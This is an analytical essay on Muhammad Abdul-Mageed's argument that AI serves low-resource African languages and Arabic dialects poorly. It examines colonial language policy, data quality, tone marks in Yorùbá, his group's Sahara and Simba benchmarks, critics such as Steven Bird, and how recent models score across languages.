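# Muhammad Abdul-Mageed's argument that AI neglects low-resource languages and their speakers

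## What does Abdul-Mageed argue, and why does he call it a matter of fairness?

Muhammad Abdul-Mageed is a computer scientist and linguist who builds language software for Arabic and African languages. He is an associate professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, where he holds a Canada Research Chair in natural language processing and machine learning and directs the Deep Learning & NLP Group, which he founded. On his website's *Research* page, he describes his goal as "more equitable" machines that are also efficient and socially aware. He was a visiting associate professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi in 2023, and MBZUAI's faculty profile, *Muhammad Abdul-Mageed*, lists him as an adjunct. According to his own speaker's biography, he has also advised the Canadian government on generative AI policy. In UBC News'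 *UBC experts on the federal government’s AI strategy* (2026), the university offered him to journalists as an expert on AI safety and multilingual AI.

Abdul-Mageed argues that companies and researchers build AI mainly for English and a few other languages, that speakers of other languages benefit much less from it, and that this will widen existing inequalities. He has made this argument piece by piece over several years in interviews, talks and joint papers, the papers often with Ife Adebara, his former doctoral student.

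### The basic terms

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software to process and produce human language, such as translation programs and voice assistants. Much of it now relies on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict and generate language from very large amounts of text. An LLM learns a language from the text its developers train it on, not from grammar rules, so it will handle a language badly if that text contains little of it.

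A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable data and few tools. English is the clearest example of a high-resource language, but neither label depends on the number of speakers. In UBC Language Sciences' *UBC scholar, Ife Adebara, helping AI overcome its language barrier* (2023), an interviewer asked Adebara whether somebody could build a ChatGPT for Swahili, Zulu or Yoruba. She answered that there was barely enough data for any of them, although each has millions of speakers. Most African countries, she explained, run their governments, schools and health services in English, French or Portuguese, and the written record is in those languages too. Everyday conversation in Yoruba, at home or in the market, can leave no data for training a model.

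Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabic speakers share, differs from the regional dialects of everyday speech, and people switch between the two. A tool that handles a newspaper article may therefore fail with a text message from Cairo or Casablanca, so "linguistic equity", meaning fair access to language technology that works, has to cover dialects as well as languages.

### His statements from 2021 to 2026

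Abdul-Mageed made an early version of his argument before ChatGPT existed, and it concerned a concrete harm, the lack of information. In UBC Advanced Research Computing's *Dr. Muhammad Abdul-Mageed* (2021), a profile mostly about the university's computing cluster, he mentions his work on translation for Arabic and other African languages. He says people lack the material that other countries have because "there's no translation available for medication, education, news and other valuable information."

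A year later, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2022) made a much broader complaint in *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*. They write that Western societies developed most modern NLP, and that the resulting technologies reflect the values, norms and beliefs of those societies "and serve their needs". They add that the methods also come from those societies. They estimate that perhaps two dozen of the more than 7,000 living languages are well supported. They propose an alternative, Afrocentric NLP, in which developers would choose what to build, and how to build, evaluate and deploy it, based on the needs of African communities.

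Abdul-Mageed objects to who controls the technology as well as to how few languages it covers. These are separate problems, because a company could add two hundred African languages to its chatbot and still make every decision about it in California.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought Abdul-Mageed press attention, but on another subject. UBC iSchool's *Muhammad Abdul-Mageed* lists comments to MIT Technology Review, Euronews and the French newspaper Libération. The first two asked him about detecting machine-written text. In MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text* (2022), he explains that one can retrain a language model to tell human from machine writing, but that this takes powerful computers and a degree of access to the underlying model that technology companies do not allow. He told Khatsenkova (2023), in *ChatGPT*, that building detectors was like chasing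 a moving target. He does not discuss neglected languages in either article, so neither is evidence for his argument about them.

Abdul-Mageed gave his clearest short statement of the argument in December 2023, speaking to MBZUAI, his host university, for *Polyglot programs* (2023). His group was then presenting studies of Arabic and of social meaning across 64 languages at a major NLP conference in Singapore. He said that technologies are becoming pervasive and progress is quick, and that if developers keep working in English and a few other languages while ignoring thousands of others, "we will only widen the already existing gaps that exist in the world today." He also said he was optimistic about collaboration across borders and hoped that computers could improve education, health and wellbeing.

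In October 2024, Abdul-Mageed gave a talk in Alexandria, Egypt. His slides, *Afro-Arabic AI* (Abdul-Mageed, 2024), present the language question alongside one from AI safety. Early headings read "The Alignment Problem" and "What to Align to?" Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend. A slide on cultural bias follows, citing a finding by Durmus and colleagues that language models' answers resemble opinions in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe more than those elsewhere. Another, headed "ChatGPT Language Bias", cites work by his own group. Most of the remaining slides cover Arab and African cultures and the models his group has built for them. The headings show which questions he raised, but not how he answered them.

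By February 2026, when he spoke at KAUST, a science and technology university in Saudi Arabia, he had turned the complaint into a research programme. Abdul-Mageed, in *From Dialects to Peptides*, proposes that AI with real impact at global scale "potentially rests on three pillars":

- The first is measuring what is missing, by testing systems on dialects, informal language and code-switching (mixing languages in one conversation), and in areas such as health, education and governance.
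- Next comes modelling culture rather than linguistic form alone, so that a system respects a community's norms and understands its figures of speech.
- The last is efficiency, meaning less computing power, delay and data, so that people outside wealthy institutions can run the result.

According to *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling*, from the language-access nonprofit CLEAR Global, Abdul-Mageed's team had already produced two sets of benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models: Sahara for African-language text and Simba for speech. Little of the KAUST abstract is about justice. It treats exclusion largely as an engineering problem, and the talk ends with the same methods applied to sequencing proteins.

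The moral side of Abdul-Mageed's argument is clearer in *Playing the language game with AI*, an undated UBC interview with Bhattacharjee about AI in language teaching. He says people should see AI as "socially embedded" rather than as an isolated tool, because a system's data and the communities it is meant for shape its performance and effects. In his courses, he pushes students to ask who benefits from a technology, who might be excluded and what its unintended consequences are. He also says multilingual models can support education, health and cultural archives when their makers design them "with equity in mind".

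### The argument, step by step

Put together, these statements amount to something like the following. The reconstruction is looser than a proof, and the numbering is not his.

1. AI is spreading quickly through society.
2. How well an AI system works for a group of people depends on the data behind it and on whom its developers had in mind.
3. For most of the world's languages the data are thin and developers have had other users in mind, so AI serves those languages poorly.
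4. Speakers of those languages therefore gain less from AI than speakers of English do, and existing gaps grow.
5. This outcome is unfair.
6. Developers, funders and governments can avoid it.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, step 5 is moral, and step 6 is mostly a claim about feasibility. Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2. Step 3 was clearly true when Abdul-Mageed and Adebara wrote in 2022. In the spring of 2023, Adebara told UBC Language Sciences that ChatGPT mainly supported English and had limited ability in about 20 other languages. Models have improved greatly since then, so only recent test results can show how far step 3 still holds.

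The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. In the MBZUAI interview, Abdul-Mageed offers it as a prediction, without figures. It assumes that AI really helps the people it serves well, which is plausible. It also assumes that others cannot get the same help through a second language, and the evidence for this is mixed. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed report that many educated Africans are literate only in a foreign language, and those who went to school in English can use an English chatbot. The people most exposed are those Adebara describes, who speak no foreign language. If that is right, the gap would also widen within countries, such as between Nigerians who speak English and those who do not, and not only between rich and poor countries.

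The gap could also widen while everyone benefits. Yoruba speakers could gain from AI and still fall further behind if English speakers gained faster. Abdul-Mageed seems to accept that both groups gain. He told Bhattacharjee that AI tools can help democratize learning by giving underrepresented communities resources they could not find or afford before. That effect would narrow gaps. He does not quantify it or the widening effect he warned of in 2023, so his account does not show which is larger.

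Abdul-Mageed assumes step 5 in his interviews and talks and does not defend it. He uses the words "equitable" and "equity", and he raises the question of who benefits and who is excluded as a prompt for students rather than a principle. Most readers will grant him the step anyway, but it still matters why the outcome is unfair, because his statements suggest different reasons. His 2021 remark is about need, since a patient without readable information on a medicine is badly off whatever anyone else has. In 2023 he objects to the gap itself. In their paper, he and Adebara add a complaint about power, which is that other people's values and priorities shape the tools.

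These reasons call for different remedies. A good translation layer on top of an English-language model would help the patient a lot. But it would not close the gap if English speakers always got the better product, and it would not change who controls the technology. Adebara, speaking for herself, adds two concerns. People may give up their own languages in order to use technology, and those whom it shuts out drop out of global conversations, which she thinks is also bad for everyone else. These are partly arguments about loss, and they would matter even to someone who doesn't care about equality.

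Step 6 distinguishes an injustice from bad luck. It is already in the wording of the 2023 warning, which is that the gaps will widen *if* developers keep doing what they are doing.

### How many people, and which languages?

In the abstract of the KAUST talk, Abdul-Mageed says his speech and language work focuses on the people of Africa and the Arabic-speaking world, whom he numbers at about 1.7 billion. This is not a count of people whom AI excludes, since it includes fluent speakers of English and French and readers of Modern Standard Arabic. In 2023 he referred to "thousands of other languages and dialects", but that is a count of languages rather than people, and many of the world's languages have few speakers.

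In its 2024 news item *Study on the paradox of 'low-resource' languages wins Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP*, MBZUAI makes the larger claim that billions of people speak the languages researchers call low-resource. The item is about other researchers' work, and the wording is the university's, not Abdul-Mageed's.

The research behind that news item raises a harder problem for general arguments about "low-resource languages". Hellina Hailu Nigatu, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had tried language models in Amharic and Tigrinya, two Ethiopian languages, and found that the models sometimes produced toxic text and sometimes did not include the languages at all. With Monojit Choudhury of MBZUAI and other colleagues, she reviewed 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 that used "low-resource" or a similar term in the title or abstract. The label covered at least four things: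 a language's social and political history, its human and digital resources, the existing linguistic knowledge and technology, and how much say its speakers have. Choudhury objects that it is "not particularly illuminating to lump languages like Hindi, Arabic and Zulu" together.

The objection affects which remedy suits a language. For a language with many speakers and little digital text, collecting data may be money well spent. Where the digital material exists but few native speakers remain, helping more people learn the language may make more sense. Nigatu also stresses that the design of the systems excludes low-resource languages and that nothing innate makes them low-resource. Abdul-Mageed agrees with her on this, since it is a version of his step 6.

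Adebara and Abdul-Mageed had drawn some of these distinctions two years earlier. They sorted 578 African languages using a scale of digital resources that Pratik Joshi, Choudhury and colleagues published in 2020. Of these, 542 fall into the bottom class, the "left-behinds", and only Afrikaans reaches the "rising stars". Adebara and Abdul-Mageed left Arabic out of the paper, explaining in a footnote that it is spread across both Africa and Asia and "has a sizeable NLP community".

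That footnote is somewhat at odds with the KAUST abstract, which groups Arabic and African dialects together as low-resource settings. The two are easier to reconcile if we consider dialects rather than whole languages. Modern Standard Arabic has researchers, datasets and models, while a regional dialect may have far fewer. His group's 2023 study concluded that OpenAI's models of the time were unlikely to be of much use to speakers of a language with so much internal variation. But dialect speakers face a different kind of disadvantage from speakers of the 542 left-behind languages. An Egyptian whom a chatbot misunderstands in dialect can often switch to the standard variety, if she has had the schooling. A speaker of a left-behind language has no standard variety with good tools, and may have to change languages altogether.

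## Why are these languages left out, and what would he change?

In their 2022 paper, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed give two main reasons African languages are left out. Governments and schools in Africa have favoured European languages for generations, which has left little text in African ones. NLP researchers have also designed their methods around languages that work differently from African ones. The paper leaves out Arabic, so it does not explain why AI handles Arabic dialects badly.

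### How language policy turns into missing data

Abdul-Mageed's account starts with colonial schools. British administrators allowed Indigenous African languages in the first years of school but banned them after the fourth year. The French, Spanish and Portuguese did not tolerate them in public. After independence, many governments kept the colonial language for official business. Of the 56 African countries that Adebara and Abdul-Mageed count, only 17 have an Indigenous national language, and in 14 of those a foreign language is still the main official one.

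Governments that recognise Indigenous languages mostly choose the most widely spoken ones. Nigeria gives regional status to three of its 512: Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Kenya gives some official status to 12 of 61, and Ghana to 10 of 73. Some of the languages left out have millions of native speakers.

Many African schools forbid pupils to speak their own languages and fine or even beat those who do, and pupils who fail their exams in the foreign language cannot continue past elementary school. As a result, many educated Africans cannot read or write the language they speak at home, and may not know which of its words are nouns or verbs. Building AI for these languages requires people to label training data, check translations and compile dictionaries, but few have the skills to do it.

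Much of what people say in these languages is never recorded, even when it is broadcast. Media organisations often read the news in local languages as well as English, then archive the English version and discard the rest. Most Africans post on social media in foreign languages, partly because most keyboards lack the symbols for marking tone, and partly because of weak writing skills and poor internet access.

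The largest source of text for many African languages is therefore religious. The Bible is available in more than 1,000 of them, and Jehovah's Witnesses have published material in about 100. A model can learn a fair amount of grammar from scripture, but not the vocabulary for things like bank loans and blood tests.

This is how 542 African languages ended up in the bottom class of the digital ranking. Another 26 are slightly better off, though most have no labelled data. Nine have small labelled datasets and some researchers working on them.

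Adebara and Abdul-Mageed argue that policy matters because every African language above the bottom class either has official status or serves as a common language between communities. This is suggestive, but governments tend to recognise languages with many speakers, which would probably have more text anyway. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed's own tables also show that status is not enough. Seychelles Creole is a national language, and Mende and Temne have regional status in Sierra Leone, yet all three are in the bottom class. The researchers' partial answer is that governments often do little to carry out their own language policies.

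Ethiopia is a harder case to explain. It is one of two African countries that they list as never colonised, and it uses 31 Indigenous languages in education. Yet language models failed Nigatu in Amharic and Tigrinya. Policy probably explains much of the shortage, but it can't be the only cause. *Where Are We?* (2025), a follow-up that tested language models on African languages, again attributed the gaps to policy.

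### Methods designed for European languages

More text would not solve everything, because African languages have features that most NLP researchers have never had to deal with. About 80% of them use tone, so that the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word. Yorùbá, to spell it with its tone marks, has three tones. An acute accent marks a high tone, a grave accent marks a low one, and a vowel with no accent has a mid tone. Five words differ in nothing else:

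| Spelling | Tones | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| igbá | mid, high | calabash, basket |
| igba | mid, mid | 200 |
| ìgbà | low, low | time |
| ìgbá | low, high | garden egg (a small aubergine) |
| igbà | mid, low | rope |

Developers commonly strip the accents when cleaning data, which turns all five words into "igba". A translation system then has to infer from the rest of the sentence whether the writer meant a rope or a length of time. It also learns less in training, because one spelling has five unrelated meanings.

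Adebara and Abdul-Mageed measured the effect by training translation systems on about 31,000 pairs of Bible sentences, with and without the marks. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the marks lowered the score from 38.57 to 12.76 for Yorùbá into English, and from 32.95 to 11.51 for English into Yorùbá. The result into English is stronger evidence, because English has no tone marks for the system to get wrong.

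The drop is huge, but tone may not account for all of it. The researchers say they removed "diacritics", which in Yorùbá can include the dots under some letters as well as the accents. When they ran the same test on Bambara, a language of Mali, removing tone had a negligible effect. But the Bambara systems scored below 2 either way, so they were barely translating at all and their scores could hardly fall. The case for keeping the marks therefore rests on Yorùbá. In support of it, Ajao (2026) reports in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI* that models trained on fully marked Yorùbá text also do better at tasks such as picking out names.

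Keeping the marks also causes problems. Yorùbá spelling follows pronunciation, so a word can carry different marks in different sentences, and a small dataset may contain only a few examples of each form. Standard Hausa spelling, by contrast, leaves tone out, so the phrases for "he went", "he may go" and "he should go" can be impossible to tell apart on the page. No single rule works for both languages, so the authors want researchers to study how tone works in each language before they process its text.

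LLMs have a related problem with how they cut text into short pieces before processing it. Ajao shows that a common program for this leaves the five words of "I bought a black cap" whole but cuts the five words of the Yorùbá version into seven pieces, splitting "fìlà" (cap) and "dúdú" (black) each in two. The extra pieces make Yorùbá more expensive to process and often have no meaning in the language.

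### Errors in the data that does exist

Adebara and Abdul-Mageed also argue that much of the available data is wrong. They cite an audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues of 205 datasets involving African languages, in which at least 15 were completely wrong and 82 had incorrect or ambiguous language labels. In one widely used Yorùbá word dataset, about 135,000 of the 150,000 words belonged to other languages, such as English, French and Arabic. The main reason is that developers collect web text automatically, using software that often misidentifies African languages. Even genuine text may be faulty, as on the BBC, which uses proper Yorùbá spelling only in its headlines.

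The tests also contain errors. A native Yorùbá speaker who is also a linguist checked a random 57% of the Yorùbá part of Flores-101, a set of sentences for testing translation in 101 languages. The check found incorrect tone marks in 12.4% of cases, spelling errors in 5.29% and inconsistent spellings in 2.7%. A system that wrote the correct word could therefore lose points for not matching a mistake in the answer key. The check was preliminary and only one checker is mentioned, so a second might sometimes have disagreed about tone. Still, the errors are common enough that small differences between systems' scores on this test may mean very little.

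### What they would change

In Afrocentric NLP, as Adebara and Abdul-Mageed conceive it, data and tools for health and education come first. They rarely spell out who should act, but their main recommendations imply it:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Governments | Teach Indigenous languages beyond the first years of school, require their use in government and media, and pay for teachers and materials |
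| Public bodies, businesses and broadcasters | Archive in Indigenous languages what they now archive only in foreign ones |
| NLP researchers | Work with linguists and native speakers, inspect data by hand, build better language identification tools, and obtain consent |
| Funders | Pay linguists and language experts as well as programmers |
| Conference organisers | Keep dedicated tracks for low-resource languages |

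They also ask anyone who collects data to respect data sovereignty, a community's right to control the data it produces. They worry that others could use this data for surveillance and censorship.

Of these proposals, archiving seems to offer the most for the effort, since a station that already broadcasts in Igbo only has to stop discarding its recordings. Literacy would take much longer to help, because a child who starts school in her own language this year will not be checking translations for well over a decade. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed still insist on it, writing that they see no "flourishing future for African NLP" without it.

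Researchers have since partly got around the literacy problem by recording speech. In African Next Voices, a network of African universities and organisations records people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa reading aloud and talking freely on subjects such as health, farming and money. Adebara is one of the researchers behind it. According to Amii's *Ife Adebara*, she now teaches at the University of Alberta and is chief technology officer of EqualyzAI, a company she co-founded.

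The project follows several of the 2022 recommendations. According to *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025), every speaker gives informed consent and is paid fairly, and the terms on data rights are clear. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reports that the first release had 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, free for developers to use. Way With Words' *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level* gives a later total of more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages, citing a count by Lanfrica, a catalogue of African language resources.

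Google has released its own speech collection, made with African partners. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* reports over 11,000 hours in 21 languages, but only about 1,250 hours have the transcriptions developers need to train ordinary speech recognition. Somebody has to write those transcriptions, so recording speech reduces the need for literate speakers but doesn't remove it.

Both projects include languages that were already among the better-resourced in Africa, such as Hausa and Yoruba. African Next Voices also covers Maasai and Nigerian Pidgin, which were in the bottom class in 2022, but hundreds of other languages in that class still have nothing comparable. Recordings also don't change which languages ministries write in. Adebara has worked on that separately, and told UBC News in 2023 that she was urging African governments to use African languages for official business (*UBC scholar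 helping AI overcome its language barrier*).

### Do the communities want this technology?

Steven Bird, a computational linguist at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, thinks many communities have other priorities. His paper *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) describes a UNESCO conference called Language Technologies for All. After two days of enthusiasm from technologists, Lorna Williams of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada told the audience that the task was to maintain Indigenous languages "from our ways". At a meeting in Australia, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, said that reconnecting with people and country revives a language, and that an app does not.

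Bird, who had built language apps himself, came to believe that treating a language as data alienates its speakers, and that technology does nothing about the injustices that endanger it. He does not reject all technology. In *Centering the Speech Community*, he and Yibarbuk report on five years of working together in a remote Australian community, where they tried out simple tools for a mainly oral society.

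Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, makes the argument more general. He separates languages that have a standard written form, or are acquiring one, from small and mostly oral "local languages", whose speakers usually also know a "contact language" for dealing with outsiders. In a tsunami, he argues, a warning in the contact language is enough, because bilingual people will pass it on and adapt it, perhaps better than a machine would. During one crisis, officials told Aboriginal people in overcrowded houses to stand apart from each other. This was easy to translate, but the people had no room to do it. "Stay in your family groups" would have made more sense.

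Bird (2026) adds a practical objection in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*. He writes that 90% of languages outside the most widely spoken ones have no standard written form, and that there will never be enough data to build robust models for them.

Bird agrees with much of Adebara and Abdul-Mageed's Afrocentric proposal. All three want communities to decide what to build, and object to outsiders who take data and leave. They differ on what communities are likely to decide. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed expect them to want schooling in their own languages, consistent spelling, large datasets and translation. Bird would call much of this an attempt to make every language resemble English. Developers who took the Afrocentric principle literally would have to accept it if a community wanted none of these things, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

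The objection is weak for the larger African languages. Bird himself gives Zulu as a language whose speakers want the technology, and the same is very likely true of Yoruba and Hausa. The objection is stronger for the smallest languages in the bottom class, but it still depends on people knowing a contact language that AI handles well, and Adebara says many Africans speak no foreign language. Relying on a bilingual neighbour is also a poor substitute for using the technology directly when the question is about HIV or a debt.

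A contact language doesn't have to be European, though. Hausa, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin all connect people with different first languages, so making AI work well in them could help many speakers of small languages without the need to collect data in every village. The choice of languages in African Next Voices largely fits Bird's advice on this point.

### Governments or AI companies?

A critic could also say that this account is too easy on AI companies. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed complain that Western values shape the technology, and they warn against extractive practices. But they make no demands of AI companies by name, and they list Google and Microsoft among the funders of African NLP. Marivate and colleagues likewise blame the shortage of data on "decades of policy choices" about schools, media and government.

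Companies have helped fund some of this work. Google and the chipmaker AMD backed Adebara's language identification system, AfroLID, and Meta helped fund African Next Voices. This funding is a reason to look elsewhere for the missing criticism, but it isn't evidence that funding shaped the argument. The 2022 paper acknowledges only Canadian research funders and computing facilities.

Ajao also blames colonial language policy, but she adds weak research infrastructure and the concentration of AI development in rich countries. Like Nigatu, she blames neglect rather than any feature of the languages.

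The best evidence for her side comes from small African companies. Paul Azunre, who founded the Ghanaian translation service Khaya.ai, told the MacArthur Foundation that big technology companies generate African-language data by automatic methods that they would not accept for their own languages. The foundation also reports that Lesan, a company specialising in Amharic and Tigrinya, has outperformed Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in both languages. Lesan paid speakers of different dialects for their expertise instead of relying on web text. The foundation gives no scores, and it funds an institute that works with Lesan, so its report is weaker evidence than an independent test.

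If the comparison holds, it counts against an explanation based on policy alone, because Google and Lesan faced the same shortage of Tigrinya text. Governments made good data scarce and therefore expensive, but companies decide whether to pay for it. The main grant for African Next Voices was $2.2 million, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, and a large AI company could easily afford that amount. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed could accept this and still keep their account of the shortage. They would only have to add a recommendation that companies selling a product in Tigrinya pay Tigrinya speakers to create and check the data.

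## How large is the gap, and do his group's tests show its cause?

In 2025, Abdul-Mageed's group published two sets of tests, one on text and one on speech. They bear on step 3 of his argument, that AI serves most languages poorly. In both sets, the models of the time did badly in many African languages. The tests are weaker evidence about the cause of that poor performance than about the performance itself. They are dated, since the leading models now answer exam questions in Yoruba and Swahili almost as well as in English.

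### What the Sahara benchmark covers

For *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Abdul-Mageed and three colleagues assembled the Sahara benchmark, mostly from other researchers' published datasets. It has 30 datasets for 16 tasks and covers 517 languages from 50 of Africa's 54 countries.

Sahara covers 517 languages, but only 45 of them have more than one dataset. The other 472 appear only in language identification, the task of naming the language a text is written in. For those languages, Sahara does not test whether a model can answer a question or translate a sentence. Amharic has the most datasets, with 11, followed by Yoruba with ten and Hausa with nine.

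Several of the harder tests are translations from English. The ones on inference, general knowledge and maths come from *IrokoBench* (2024), for which David Adelani and colleagues had people translate existing tests into African languages. Adebara and her colleagues point out that such translations contain many borrowed words and don't always reflect how people use the language. Translation can also make the answer key wrong. Yoruba has few adjectives, so an English adjective may become a noun or a verb, and the original label may no longer fit the sentence. A model could do well on text translated from English and still struggle with what Yoruba speakers write.

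The researchers gave 13 models a few worked examples of each task, then tested them on a random sample of 600 items per task. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How the models scored

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, although other models beat it on several tasks. The figures below are percentages, except for the translation scores, which are in BLEU.

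| Task | African languages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 25 | 85.19 | 85.19 (Claude) |
| Inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16 | 82.65 | 82.65 (Claude) |
| General knowledge | 16 | 75.00 | 76.67 (Gemma 2 27B) |
| Mathematical word problems | 16 | 22.34 | 22.34 (Claude) |
| Translation | 29 | 18.34 | 18.34 (Claude) |
| Picking out names | 27 | 16.94 | 49.71 (Gemma 2 27B) |
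| Language identification | 517 | 13.34 | 20.56 (GPT-4o) |

Claude translated from these languages much better than into them. Its translations into English averaged about 19 BLEU, while its translations into African languages averaged about 9 from English and 11 from French. Part of the difference may come from BLEU itself, which counts matching words. A language like Zulu uses one long word where English uses several, so one wrong ending can make the whole word count as a mismatch. Still, scores around 10 are low in any language.

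Claude's overall score was 38.85. The researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters (classification, text generation, question answering and word labelling), averaged the scores within each, and then averaged the four results:

(60.06 + 20.31 + 59.63 + 15.40) ÷ 4 = 38.85

This number has no plain meaning because it combines different kinds of scores. An accuracy of 60 means that the model was right six times in ten, but a BLEU score of 20 does not mean that a fifth of the translation was right, since even a second good human translator would score well below 100. The total also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Labelling parts of speech, which Sahara tests only in Igbo, makes up a twelfth of it, while language identification, which covers all 517 languages, makes up a twentieth.

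The word-labelling cluster pulls Claude's total down a lot, and I would not put much weight on it.

Claude scored 16.94% at identifying names, while Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, scored 27.90%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at these languages. Labelling tasks require answers in a strict format, so Claude may have lost points for formatting. If Claude had matched GPT-4o's average on the labelling tasks, its overall score would have been about 42.

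The language identification score is also hard to interpret because the sample size is unclear. With 600 texts and 517 languages, each language would have had about one text, far too few to measure a model's ability in it. But the real sample seems to have been different. The paper's appendix gives each language an F1 score, which combines how many of its texts the model identified with how often the model was right when it named that language. Only about 50 languages reach 50 or more, and the best are near 90. With one text per language, the only possible scores from 50 upwards would be 50, 67 and 100. GPT-4o's 20.56% does not fit 600 items either, since 123 correct answers would make 20.5% and 124 would make 20.67%. The score also measures whether a model can name a language, which is different from understanding it, and the researchers note that many languages have several names.

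Small samples are also a problem for the other tasks. If the 600 inference questions were spread evenly over 16 languages, each language would have about 37. A score of 80% in one language would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

Sahara's main results include no English scores, so they do not measure the gap with English. OpenAI did measure it in the system card for GPT-4o, using school science questions from a test called ARC-Easy in English and five African languages:

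| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o's gap with English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 94.8 | – |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 86.5 | 8.3 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 71.4 | 23.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 70.0 | 24.8 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 65.8 | 29.0 |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right. GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than that in Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba. GPT-4o did far better, but it still got about a third of the Yoruba questions wrong, compared with one in twenty of the English ones.

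### Does language policy explain the scores?

Adebara and her colleagues write that their results demonstrate how differences in data caused by policy "directly impact model effectiveness". This claim holds only if policy determines how much data a language has and data determines how well models perform.

Experiments provide good evidence that more training data improves performance. CLEAR Global describes tests in which researchers trained speech recognition systems on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. One system made 10.9 errors per 100 words with 100 hours of recordings and 9.82 with 200 hours. Across the project's languages and systems, each doubling of the data cut errors by about 19%, a figure CLEAR Global calls illustrative. Data quality also mattered. A system trained on about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, still made 25 errors per 100 words,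 probably because some recordings had missing or inconsistent transcriptions.

The evidence that policy determines the data is only a correlation. The 45 languages with several datasets, the researchers write, "generally hold official status or are spoken by a significant majority" in their countries. That description covers both official and majority languages, so speaker numbers could still explain the data, as in the 2022 paper. Wealth could also matter, since Afrikaans, one of the languages the models handled best, has many relatively well-off speakers. Its similarity to Dutch probably helps models learn it too.

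Researchers' interests may be another cause. Nigerian Pidgin is not one of the three languages with regional status in Nigeria, yet Sahara has Pidgin data for translation, summarisation, sentiment and names. Some of this data comes from Masakhane, a network of African language researchers.

A stronger test would follow one language before and after a government changed its policy, or compare a language across a border where it has official status on only one side. The paper contains neither comparison. Its results are compatible with the policy explanation, but they would look much the same if speaker numbers, money and research interest were the main causes.

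### What the speech data adds

The group's speech study allows a partial check, because it compares the amount of data with the number of speakers. Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Voice of a Continent*, gathered about 8,605 hours of public recordings. They found data for only 61 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, and most of the 61 had less than an hour. The number of speakers was a poor guide to the amount of audio:

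| Language | Speakers | Hours of audio | Hours per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | about 120 million | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Oromo | 45 million | 34 | 0.8 |
| Swati | 4.7 million | 307 | 65 |
| South Ndebele | 2.4 million | 223 | 93 |

Swati and South Ndebele, two fairly small languages, have more audio than Oromo, which has many times as many speakers. This weakens the idea that speaker numbers explain everything. It is also the best support for the policy account, because official status apparently helped the two languages get more audio. Both are official languages of South Africa, and one large speech collection covers all 11 languages that were official there when it was made.

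But policy cannot explain why Nigerian Pidgin has several text datasets and almost no speech data, since the same policy applies to both. Elmadany and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to "targeted collection efforts". Most of the Kinyarwanda recordings come from one project, Mozilla's Common Voice, and most of the Igbo recordings come from another, NaijaVoices. African Next Voices has since begun recording Nigerian Pidgin, which required a grant but no new language law.

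Elmadany and colleagues nevertheless say that media use, archiving and collection projects are "directly related" to language policy. They support this by citing *Where Are We?*. CLEAR Global's article, which also draws on that paper, repeats the link between policy and performance. Both restate the claim without adding independent evidence.

The study also introduced SimbaBench, a benchmark for speech recognition, speech synthesis and spoken language identification. On speech recognition, the best existing open model, Meta's MMS, averaged about 76 errors per 100 words. OpenAI's Whisper averaged 612, because words that nobody said also count as errors. The researchers then trained several models further on about five hours of recordings per language, and the best of these averaged 42. In Asante Twi, a language variety spoken in Ghana, errors fell from 84 per 100 words with MMS to 7, although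 the test recordings were about finance and probably had a narrow vocabulary.

That is a large improvement for very little data, and it supports Abdul-Mageed's claim that developers can reduce the gap. But Tigrinya and Susu, a language of Guinea, still had more than 100 errors per 100 words. Results also varied greatly with the type of recording. The best model made about 24 errors per 100 words on one set of Zulu recordings and 109 on another made over the telephone, as a call to a clinic would be.

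### Are newer models closing the gap?

All these results come from old models, and on some tests the gap has since nearly closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives current scores on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as a share of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yoruba, 99.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in Arabic. In an earlier version, the best model reached 78.9% in Yoruba and the weakest 46.1%. The two versions use different translations, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large for the translations to explain.

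Other companies' models show a similar pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 95 in English and averages 93 across all languages tested in Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*.

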